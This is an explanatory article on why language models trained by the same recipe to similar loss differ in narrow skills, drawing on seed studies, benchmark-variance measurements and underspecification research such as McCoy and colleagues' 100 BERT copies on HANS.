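# How language models trained the same way to the same loss come to differ in specific abilities

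## How two training runs can reach the same loss and behave differently

Training a language model twice by the same recipe produces two different networks, which usually score almost the same on broad tests but can differ widely on a narrow skill. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, Google's language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test for that task, but they scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object (if the doctor visited the lawyer, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor). Researchers disagree about how common such gaps are and whether larger models still have them.

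### Training runs, seeds and what the seed leaves open

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. A training run takes the network from its starting weights to its final weights. The starting weights are random numbers, called the initialisation. The training program gives the network a batch of text, calculates how to change each weight so that the network predicts that batch slightly better, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats this step with the next batch. For Pythia, an openly released family of models that researchers use to study training, a run consisted of 143,000 steps over about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Pythia's developers saved 154 from each run.

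The random parts of this procedure are the initial weights and the order of the data. A computer generates both by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the random seed, so the same seed gives the same initial weights and data order every time. Some researchers use a separate seed for each, so that they can vary the initial weights while keeping the data order fixed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, whose measurements are discussed below.

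A new random seed changes different things in different studies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Its software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes both the sequences and their order. McCoy and colleagues changed much less. They started with one BERT model that had finished pretraining, the long first training on general text, and fine-tuned 100 copies of it, which means training each one briefly on a particular task. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the examples. The 66-point range therefore arose among models that shared nearly all of their starting weights. That makes it more striking, but it is not direct evidence about models that differ from the first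 step of pretraining.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ because computers round to a limited number of digits after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again, but adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently. The resulting variation is called hardware nondeterminism. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), developers can force repeatable arithmetic within one GPU architecture but not between two, such as Nvidia's V100 and H100, and the resulting models can match in overall accuracy while their individual predictions differ widely.

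Training amplifies differences as small as the last digit of a number. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, and the resulting models varied about as much as models that differ in other sources of randomness. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all other noise from training, copied a network partway through, disturbed one copy and trained both to the end. Changing one weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but making the same change later was not.

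*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, gives a rough idea of how much variation the hardware adds. In eight repeat runs with the same nominal seed, on four models of up to 720 million parameters, the loss, a measure of error, varied by at most 0.0029. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by running most of their jobs on Google's TPU chips with arithmetic that repeats bit for bit, and the randomness in their runs came only from the initialisation and the data order.

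### Loss and the scaling fit

Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p_i is the probability that it gave to the token that really came at position i, then over n tokens

L = −(1/n) · (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n)

and lower is better. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats; one to which it gave 1% costs 4.6. The best 300-million-parameter model that Kim and colleagues trained under their main recipe had a loss of 3.57, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.8% for the correct token, as a geometric average.

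They computed that figure on a validation set, which is text from the same collection of web pages that they kept out of training. Test data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, while data that differ from the training data in some systematic way are out-of-distribution. The subject-object swaps are out-of-distribution because McCoy and an earlier team wrote them to defeat the shortcuts that a model can learn from ordinary examples. The boundary is blurry for a model trained on a large part of the web, which contains a little of nearly everything, so it is often better to ask how rare a kind of text is than whether it is in-distribution.

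Large runs are expensive, so developers train several smaller models, fit a curve through their losses and read off the loss that a larger model should reach. This is a scaling fit. The usual form is a power law with a floor:

L(N) = A / N^α + E

In the scaling curve L(N) = A / N^α + E, N is the number of parameters and E is the loss that the curve approaches as N grows. A and α set how far above E a small model's loss starts and how quickly the gap shrinks as the model grows. Kim and colleagues fitted L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions, to four models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the same 200 million tokens. The curve predicts a loss of about 3.60 for a model of 300 million parameters, against the 3.57 they measured, and about 3.51 for one of 600 million, so doubling the model from 300 million parameters lowers the predicted loss by roughly 0.09 nats.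 The constants depend on the training recipe and dataset. The 2022 Chinchilla work, a standard reference for scaling fits, has an exponent of 0.34, compared with 1.02 for Kim and colleagues.

### What "equal loss" means

Two runs never reach exactly the same loss, so a natural way to judge whether their losses are equal is to compare the difference with how much loss varies between runs that differ only in their random seeds. Kim and colleagues measured this variation for their 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. They trained five models varying both the initialisation and data order seeds, five varying only the initialisation, and five varying only the data order. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 nats, respectively.

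Five runs give a standard deviation only to within about a third of its value, so the differences among these three numbers are too small to interpret. But if the two causes added independently, their standard deviations of 0.0076 and 0.0072 would combine to 0.0105, and the measured value with both present is 0.0082. The sample is small, but we would expect this if training amplifies any disturbance to about the same size, so that a second disturbance adds little to the first. Kim and colleagues interpret their numbers in much the same way.

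So two runs count as having equal loss when their losses differ by no more than this spread would produce. If final losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.0082, two runs of the same recipe will typically end about 0.009 apart, and one pair in twenty will end more than 0.023 apart.

A second measurement gives the same order of magnitude. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, retrained a model of 124 million parameters and measured the average gap between pairs of training curves. The gap was 0.0111 when they changed only the initialisation and 0.0162 when they changed only the data order. These gaps are averaged over the whole run, so they differ from the spread of final losses. The second figure probably also includes some difference in the text itself, because two runs with different data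 orders train on different batches at any given step. Liu and colleagues also point out that comparisons of training algorithms routinely treat a loss difference of about 0.01 as meaningful, although that is no larger than the gap between two seeds.

It is harder to say whether 0.008 holds for much bigger models, because few people pay to repeat a large run. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly all of its models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. It describes such repetition as uncommon and cites comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters that used only one run per method. Kim and colleagues' setup is also unusual. Their 300-million-parameter model trained on fewer tokens than it had parameters and went over the same text 16 times, whereas a normal pretraining run has far more text and little need to repeat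 it. The 0.008 figure is best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Models with similar losses can have very different benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on 1.3-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia text stayed relatively stable across seeds, as did their accuracy on one benchmark. Accuracy on the others varied greatly, even when the data order stayed the same and only the initialisation changed.

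### Why a rare skill hardly moves the loss

If a skill lowers a model's loss by s nats on each of a fraction f of all tokens, it lowers the overall loss by f × s. For example, a skill might matter for one token in 100,000 and lower the loss there by 3 nats. That is a large gain on those tokens, since it multiplies the probability of the correct token by e³, or about 20 (from 4% to 80%, for instance). But the overall loss falls by only 0.00001 × 3 = 0.00003. The spread in loss between runs, 0.0082, is more than 250 times as large.

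Kim and colleagues' validation set, for example, holds 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. A loss of 3.57 nats per token totals about 15 million nats. About 42 of the tokens would require the skill, and a model that had it would reduce the total loss by about 126 nats.

Averaging over many runs is impractical. It would take about 150,000 runs with the skill and as many without it to bring the standard error of the difference in mean loss down to 0.00003. A skill that lowers the loss by 3 nats on each token where it matters has to matter for about one token in 365 to shift the overall loss by one standard deviation. Differences can also cancel, so two runs may each have dozens of rare skills that the other lacks and still have about the same loss.

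On a test in which every question needs the skill, f is 1 and the full 3-nat difference shows up, so a narrow test can separate two models that the average loss over ordinary text cannot. In the out-of-distribution case, f may be practically zero in the ordinary test data, and then even a perfectly precise measurement of the loss would not reveal the difference.

Equal loss leaves room for large differences in a skill, but that doesn't mean runs actually differ. Even a skill with no visible effect on the final loss gets practice. If one training token in 100,000 calls for it, a run of 300 billion tokens includes 3 million such tokens, and the training program corrects the weights on each of them as it would for any other badly predicted token. Only experiments can show whether every run learns the skill from those tokens or only some do, and researchers have drawn three different conclusions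 from such experiments.

Van der Wal and colleagues, who found pretraining "largely stable", hold that differences between runs are small, apart from an occasional run that goes wrong. Other researchers argue that the same training procedure can produce many models that perform similarly on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere, which is called underspecification. Others argue that models acquire each skill by chance, with odds that rise with scale, so a skill's scores across otherwise identical runs can be bimodal, with one group of successes and another of failures.

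## The case that differences between runs are small

On this view, any single run of a training recipe gives a result close to the recipe's average. A developer can therefore train one model of each size, treat each as typical of its recipe unless something visibly went wrong during training, and spend the rest of the budget on a bigger model instead of repeat runs.

### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues tested their fifty models on eight benchmarks. These cover school science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and SciQ), everyday physics (PIQA), predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA), logical reasoning (LogiQA) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC and WinoGrande). Larger models scored higher, and the ten runs of each size mostly followed the same curve through training. All the models did about as well as guessing on ARC Challenge, LogiQA, WSC and WinoGrande, so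 the researchers used only the other four to search for unusual runs.

For each model size and test, van der Wal and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten final accuracies and counted a run as an outlier if it fell more than two standard deviations from the mean. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. They were also the only two with loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss during training, and their weights began to look unusual well before their scores dropped. A developer can see a loss spike without a second run to compare, so this result supports the advice to train once and check that the run looks healthy.

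The runs also resembled each other internally. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read parts of speech, names, sentiment and other properties from the models' activations. The probes gave similar results across seeds.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared the probabilities that models assign to text. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode text sampled from one model using a code built for another. It was about 0.1 bits per byte between copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia trained from different seeds, and ranged from 0.15 to 1.7 between Pythia models of different sizes. Compressing a model's weights to 8 bits each, a common way to save memory, changed the predictions of fifty popular models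 by a median of 0.44 bits per byte. So a new seed seems to change a model's predictions less than compression does, although the two figures come from different models.

The 0.1 figure covers only healthy runs, because Kishino and colleagues left out seeds 3 and 4. Their 10,000 passages also came from the Pile, the collection that Pythia trained on, and they did not test text from other domains.

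### Error from the questions and variation between runs

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated a much larger training run before van der Wal and colleagues did their work. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, they trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, using the same data in the same order, so only the initialisation differed. The table gives their results on nine of fourteen tests.

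| Test | Questions | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation across the ten runs (points) | Standard error from the finite number of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU-Cloze (the same questions in another format) | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of difficult tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
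| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

The mean scores come from the end of training. The standard deviations are averages over 21 checkpoints, and the final checkpoints alone give somewhat different values (for example, 0.12 for HellaSwag and 1.75 for HumanEval).

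The last two columns measure different things. A test is a sample from all the questions that its makers could have written, and a model may do better or worse on the sample than it would on the rest. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For COPA, with p = 0.788 and n = 100, the test-sampling error is about 4.1 points. It applies when judging how good one model is at a kind of question. A developer comparing two recipes also needs to know the variation between runs, which is how much the score would change if the same recipe were run again. Madaan and colleagues point out that a developer can calculate test-sampling error from a single run, but needs several expensive runs to measure the variation between them.

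Variation between runs is usually the smaller of the two because all the models answer the same questions. If the sample happens to be easy, all ten scores go up together and the gaps between them stay the same. Only questions that some runs get right and others get wrong can separate the runs. Suppose that a share q_i of all runs would answer question i correctly, and that a run's luck on one question is unrelated to its luck on another. The variance of the score across runs is then

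(1/n²) · [ q_1(1 − q_1) + q_2(1 − q_2) + … + q_n(1 − q_n) ]

A question that every run gets right, or that every run gets wrong, adds nothing to the variance in scores across runs. If every run gets the same 60 questions right and the same 20 wrong on a test of 100, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right, the average score is 70%. The standard error from sampling questions is then 4.6 points, but the standard deviation across runs is only 2.2 points.

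Variation between runs is sometimes larger than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed. Sampling error on its 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large.

Some of the variation between runs comes from scoring answers as right or wrong, because a tiny change in a model's probabilities can flip a close decision. On PIQA, the accuracy of the ten 7B models averaged about 77%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. When Madaan and colleagues instead scored the probability that the models put on an answer, the average was 0.5168 and the standard deviation only 0.0003. They use the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation to judge how well a score separates signal from noise, and it was much higher for probabilities on every test where they compared the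 two. But a model with no skill can also have a high ratio. On MMLU, where the ten models were close to guessing, the ratio was 348.

### Lucky seeds

If differences between runs are small, the higher scores of some seeds need an explanation. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, tested whether the higher-scoring seeds produce better models. He trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the training data, the classifiers averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

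He then split the test pictures into two halves of 5,000. If some seeds produce better models, the runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other, but they hardly did. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Retraining until a run scores above 95% would therefore be a waste of effort, because the improvement would disappear on new pictures.

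Jordan found that errors on different pictures were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and in fact 21.83% did. Using the formula above, he predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points across runs, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess is what remains for real differences in quality:

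(variance of real quality) ≈ (observed variance) − (variance predicted from independent errors)

By this estimate, accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, roughly a fifth of that on the actual test.

Jordan also showed how to predict the spread without repeated training runs. Among pictures that 30–40% of runs label "cat", about 30–40% are cats. Where this property holds and there are only two classes, the variance in accuracy across runs is approximately e/(2n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of test examples. A classifier with a 10% error rate on 1,000 examples should have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across runs. The formula fitted 511 two-class versions of the picture task almost perfectly.

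The result depends on long training. Jordan estimated that real quality varied by 0.52 points between runs that made only four passes through the data. Those that did well on one half of the test tended to do well on the other. Language models usually go through most of their pretraining text about once, but there is so much of it that it is unclear whether they resemble the short runs or the long ones.

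### What a single run can reveal

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose using the last few checkpoints of a single training run to estimate the noise in a language model's scores, so that a developer can judge which scores to trust without repeating the run. They trained twenty models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders, and tested them at many checkpoints. When a test's scores varied more across the last few checkpoints of one run, they also varied more between runs. Across tests, the scatter among the final checkpoints accounted for 82% of the variation in initialisation noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise.

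This works for scores that fluctuate between checkpoints. It would miss a run that never learned a skill, because all its final checkpoints would lack the skill and its scores would look steady.

When two recipes differ enough in average score, one run of each is enough to show which is better. *ReScraper* (2026), a paper on cleaning web data, reports five 400-million-parameter runs on its own corpus and five on a rival one. Its corpus averaged 0.154 on a combined benchmark score and the rival 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The worst run on its corpus beat the best run on the rival, so comparing any one run from each would have ranked the two correctly. The paper reports repeated runs only at its smallest model size, because of the cost, and describes this as common practice.

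### Runs that score the same and answer differently

Although their overall scores were close, the PolyPythias runs often disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They compared each run with the seed-0 run of the same size. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at the peak. If a test has four options per question and the models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of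 the questions.

Ensembles also show that runs differ. Averaging several models' predictions lowers the loss only if those predictions differ, and Kim and colleagues found that changing only the initialisation, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit.

A defender of the view can reply that noise would produce this much disagreement. Jordan cites earlier work on image classifiers which found that two runs disagree roughly as often as each makes mistakes. By that standard, two models with 60% accuracy should disagree on about 40% of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 is unsurprising in models this weak.

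The spread in total scores depends on whether the disagreements between runs are scattered or clumped. Suppose 20 questions on a 1,000-question test need the same skill. If each run has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, those questions contribute a standard deviation of about 0.2 points to the total score. If half the runs have the skill and get all 20 right, while the other half get all 20 wrong, the standard deviation is 1 point, even though kappa is the same in both cases.

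The spread of total scores gives some evidence about clumping. If errors on different questions are independent, the standard deviation across runs can't exceed the standard error from sampling, because the sum in the formula above is largest when every question is equally hard. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread was smaller than a 95% confidence interval on all fourteen tests, but that interval is 1.96 times as wide as the standard error. The spread exceeds the standard error on five of the tests. On two of the five the excess is slight, and a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. On MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, however, the spread is more than one and a half times the standard error, so something made a run's answers rise or fall together. The cause need not have been a skill, since a run that tends to pick the same letter on every MMLU question would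 have a similar effect.

HellaSwag supports the view better. The ten models' scores have a spread of 0.21 points on 10,042 questions, which rules out any skill that half the runs have, half lack, and that decides more than about 42 questions. The models must be very similar in whatever most of the test measures. But if 40 questions depend on a single skill, some models could still get all of them right and others all of them wrong.

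Van der Wal and colleagues' outlier rule compares each run with the spread of its own group, so it can find a run that is unlike the others but can't show that the spread is small. It is also much less sensitive to clumps of runs that fail together. If three runs out of ten lack a skill and score equally low, and the other seven score equally high, the three sit √(7/3), or about 1.5, standard deviations below the mean, whether the gap is 2 points or 40. The rule would therefore flag none of them.

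### Skills that no run had learned

The rule can't detect differences in a skill that none of the models has. On half of van der Wal and colleagues' tests, no model had the skill. The ten 7B models had almost none on MMLU, where they scored 25.9% and guessing gives 25%. They scored 4.1% on GSM8K and 1.5% on MATH.

In MMLU's standard format, the model is given four labelled options and has to answer with a letter. In the cloze format, it is given only the question, and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. The ten models did better on the cloze format, at 37.5%, and their scores varied less. Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its score on the standard format jumped suddenly at around 800 billion tokens, and from then on it did better on that format than on the cloze one. The ten 7B models had stopped at 210 billion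 tokens, so their similar scores don't show whether ten runs would all make such a jump, or make it at the same time.

The spread also looks small when scores are low, because they have little room to fall. HumanEval's final standard deviation of 1.75 points is only a little more than the MATH average, but the average HumanEval score is 11.9%, so the deviation is about 15% of that score. A typical pair of runs might solve 17 and 22 of the 164 problems.

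The ten 7B runs shared the same data order, which is another limit on what they can show. In Kim and colleagues' runs, fixing the data order hardly reduced the spread in loss, but a skill that depends on a few rare documents might be more sensitive to when they appear in training.

### Narrow tests and unfamiliar data

*Physics of Language Models* puts the effect of the seed at 2–4 points of accuracy and treats it as a serious obstacle to comparing architectures. Much of its apparent disagreement with Madaan and colleagues may come from how the two describe the same amount of noise. The best and worst of eight runs are typically about 2.8 standard deviations apart. If "2–4 points" means that gap, the standard deviation is between 0.7 and 1.4 points, a range that includes the 0.80 that the 7B models had on ARC Challenge. Noise of that size has little effect on a rough estimate of how good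 a model is, but it makes a 1-point improvement hard to detect.

Scores averaged over many tests vary less between runs than scores on narrow tests. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of the baseline model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a group of downstream tasks, but their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, spanned 1.6 points. The paper's method, which trains the model on artificial languages before real text, raised the downstream average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. Its effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so someone who ran only one seed could have concluded either that the method hurts grammar or that it helps.

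Differences between seeds are also usually small on individual grammatical phenomena. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 phenomena under 96 training configurations. For each phenomenon and configuration, it converts accuracy to a learning score between 0 and 1 and takes the gap between the best and worst seed. The median gap was 0.020, or roughly one percentage point of accuracy for a model well above chance. But in a tenth of the combinations the gap was at least 0.160, or roughly eight points. The gaps tended to be larger on phenomena that the models had only partly learned, with average accuracy of about 75%.

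Jordan found two exceptions to his own result. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of real quality was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so some seeds of the larger model really were better than others. Other researchers have traced this instability to the fine-tuning settings and suggested fixes, such as a slower start to training.

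The other exception, test sets that differ systematically from the training data, has no such remedy. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that their real accuracy on similar photographs varied by only 0.034 points. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects, it varied by 0.257 points, more than seven times as much. Accuracy also varied much more on the other two test sets of this kind than on the ordinary one. Jordan says he doesn't know why.

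## The case that equal scores hide different behaviour

Underspecification may explain why Jordan's image classifiers varied much more on drawings than on photographs. Training on photographs doesn't determine how a classifier treats drawings, so two classifiers can be equally good at photographs and still treat drawings differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made this argument in general form and tested it on photographs, medical images and language.

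### Many models with the same score

A developer trains a model to make few errors on a set of examples, then tests it on other examples from the same source. Many different settings of the weights can bring the model's average error on data from that source close to its minimum. D'Amour and colleagues call the set of models that do this F*. Every model in F* gets about the same test score, so the score can't show which one the developer has. Arbitrary details of the training run, such as the random seed, determine which one training produces. If the models in F* respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, those details also determine how the finished model behaves on those inputs.

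The argument would fail if the models in F* all behaved alike on every input that matters, or if training arrived at the same kind of model every time. So D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with small changes, usually just a new random seed, confirmed that the models' ordinary scores stayed about the same, and tested them on data unlike the training data. They measured how much the results varied, and checked whether the ordinary scores predicted this variation and whether it was too large to come from scattered errors.

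They illustrate the problem with a model of an epidemic that has only two adjustable numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days for which a person stays infectious. In a population of N people, of whom S are still susceptible, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β · I · S/N − I/D

Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the duration of infection in days. Case counts from those weeks determine that difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 20. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 3% of the population will be ill at the peak with the first and about 58% with the second. When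 D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the result depended on the starting value of D.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. In one case, a classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model had to use them to get the best possible score, and we would expect every training run to fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With underspecification, a model that also behaves well on other data could score just as highly, and different runs fail in different ways. The main evidence for underspecification is therefore variation between runs, not a uniformly poor result on an unfamiliar test.

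### Early experiments on artificial tasks

Models that score equally well on one test can differ widely on another. *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian, 2018) reports on 50 networks trained from different random seeds to replace each symbol in a sequence with three symbols from that symbol's own set. The training sequences had five to ten symbols and no repeats. On new sequences of that kind, every network was more than 99.7% accurate. On sequences of 11 to 15 symbols, their accuracy ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%. The network that did best on these long sequences did worst on sequences with repeated symbols. Across the 50 networks the two scores had a correlation of −0.71, so networks that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

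Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 small networks to look up three-digit binary strings in tables, and to apply two tables in succession. They held back two of the eight strings for each of the 64 pairs of tables. Most networks mastered all the pairs on the strings they had practised, but only about 2% scored above 80% on the held-back strings, and 0.75% scored above 90%. A similar network got 96% of answers right when the researchers trained its internal states to follow the two steps, so the design allowed the general solution even though ordinary training rarely produced it. Liška and colleagues attribute the successes to chance events during training, such as the order of the tasks, rather than the starting weights.

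In both experiments, the researchers had trained the models on data that left out the cases that would have settled the matter. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether models vary as much after training on ordinary English.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 100 copies of BERT on three passes through MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". The copies scored within 1.2 points of each other on the standard test and gave much the same answers. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of the sentence pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

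The researchers then tested the models on HANS, which checks whether a model relies on any of three shortcuts that often work on MNLI. For each shortcut, HANS has sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. "Contradicts" and "neither" count as a single answer, so guessing scores 50%.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Pair on which the shortcut fails | Accuracy of the 100 models where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it fails |
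|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any other sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 93–98% | 5–55%, mean 28% |
| Subsequence | It implies any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 98–100% | 1–14%, mean 5% |
| Constituent | It implies any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 96–100% | 3–24%, mean 13% |

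Results were fairly stable in five of the six categories, but in two of those five because nearly every model failed. The models labelled almost everything "follows", so they scored close to 100% where the shortcuts worked and close to zero on most pairs where they didn't. The models differed clearly only on the lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails.

Even there, the variation depended on the kind of sentence. The 100 models averaged 19% on pairs that swap subject and object, with a standard deviation of 17 points and a range of 0% to 66%. On pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", they ranged from 4% to 76%. On passive sentences, none scored above 4%. The average for a category can also hide variation. Scores ranged from 14% to 70% on one kind of pair in the constituent category. In these pairs, the first sentence begins with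 something like "Unless the senators ran" and the second is "The senators ran".

If a model's errors on different questions were independent, scores with a mean of 19% would have a standard deviation of 17 points only on a test of about five questions. HANS has far more subject-object swaps than that, so a model must tend to get them right or wrong together. Scores on broad tests can hide this pattern.

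But pairs of one kind have the same structure, so a small change in how readily a model answers "follows" could flip many answers at once. The accuracies alone don't show whether the models learned different things or learned much the same thing but had different thresholds for answering "follows". None of the 100 models had mastered the distinction between subject and object, since the best scored 66% where guessing gives 50%. The models differed in how heavily they relied on the shortcut.

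### Groups that use different shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence that these models had learned different things. They took the 100 models that McCoy's team had released and blended the weights of each pair. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, the blends are

θ_α = α · θ_A + (1 − α) · θ_B

for values of α between 0 and 1. They measured the loss of each blend on ordinary MNLI examples. For some pairs of models, the loss stayed low all the way from one model to the other. For others it rose in between, which means that the two models sit in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. The researchers measured the height of this barrier as

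barrier = the largest value over α of [ L(θ_α) − α · L(θ_A) − (1 − α) · L(θ_B) ]

where L is the loss. To compare two models, they used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and then sorted the models into two groups by these distances.

Twelve models fell into the smaller group. They averaged 9.6% on the lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%. The best of the 12 scored about 16%. The sorting used only the loss on ordinary examples, not HANS data. Juneja and colleagues got a similar result with the loss on the training examples.

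The 12 models seem to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The other 88 take some account of grammar, but this leads many of them to use the constituent shortcut, which requires recognising grammatical units. Models that did well on the constituent pairs therefore tended to do badly on the lexical-overlap pairs. If the models had differed only in how readily they predicted "follows", those that did better on one kind of pair should have done better on the other too.

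Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora, and these fell into two groups as well. As training continued, some models near the boundary moved from the smaller group to the larger, but those near the centre of either group moved further into it. So more training of the same kind would probably not have brought all the models into one group.

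The groups did not have exactly equal scores on the ordinary tests, though. On MNLI, the larger group averaged 84.4% and the smaller 83.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points in each. A researcher with 100 runs could notice this gap, but a developer with one run would have no other score to compare theirs with. On the Quora task, the ordinary test separated the groups better than the diagnostic test, which used questions with scrambled word order. The groups averaged 0.879 and 0.872 on the ordinary test, a gap several times the spread within either group. On the diagnostic test they averaged 0.436 and 0.424, with a spread of about 0.005 within each group. The ordinary Quora scores therefore did carry information about the difference in behaviour, which was small.

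The result was also weaker elsewhere. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models were in one group. The other model matched them on familiar kinds of sentences and did better on unfamiliar ones. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining and a slightly different recipe, showed no clear groups on MNLI and did considerably better on the lexical-overlap pairs. With BERT, the groups mostly disappeared when the researchers first trained only the classifier and then fine-tuned the whole model.

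### Fifty image models

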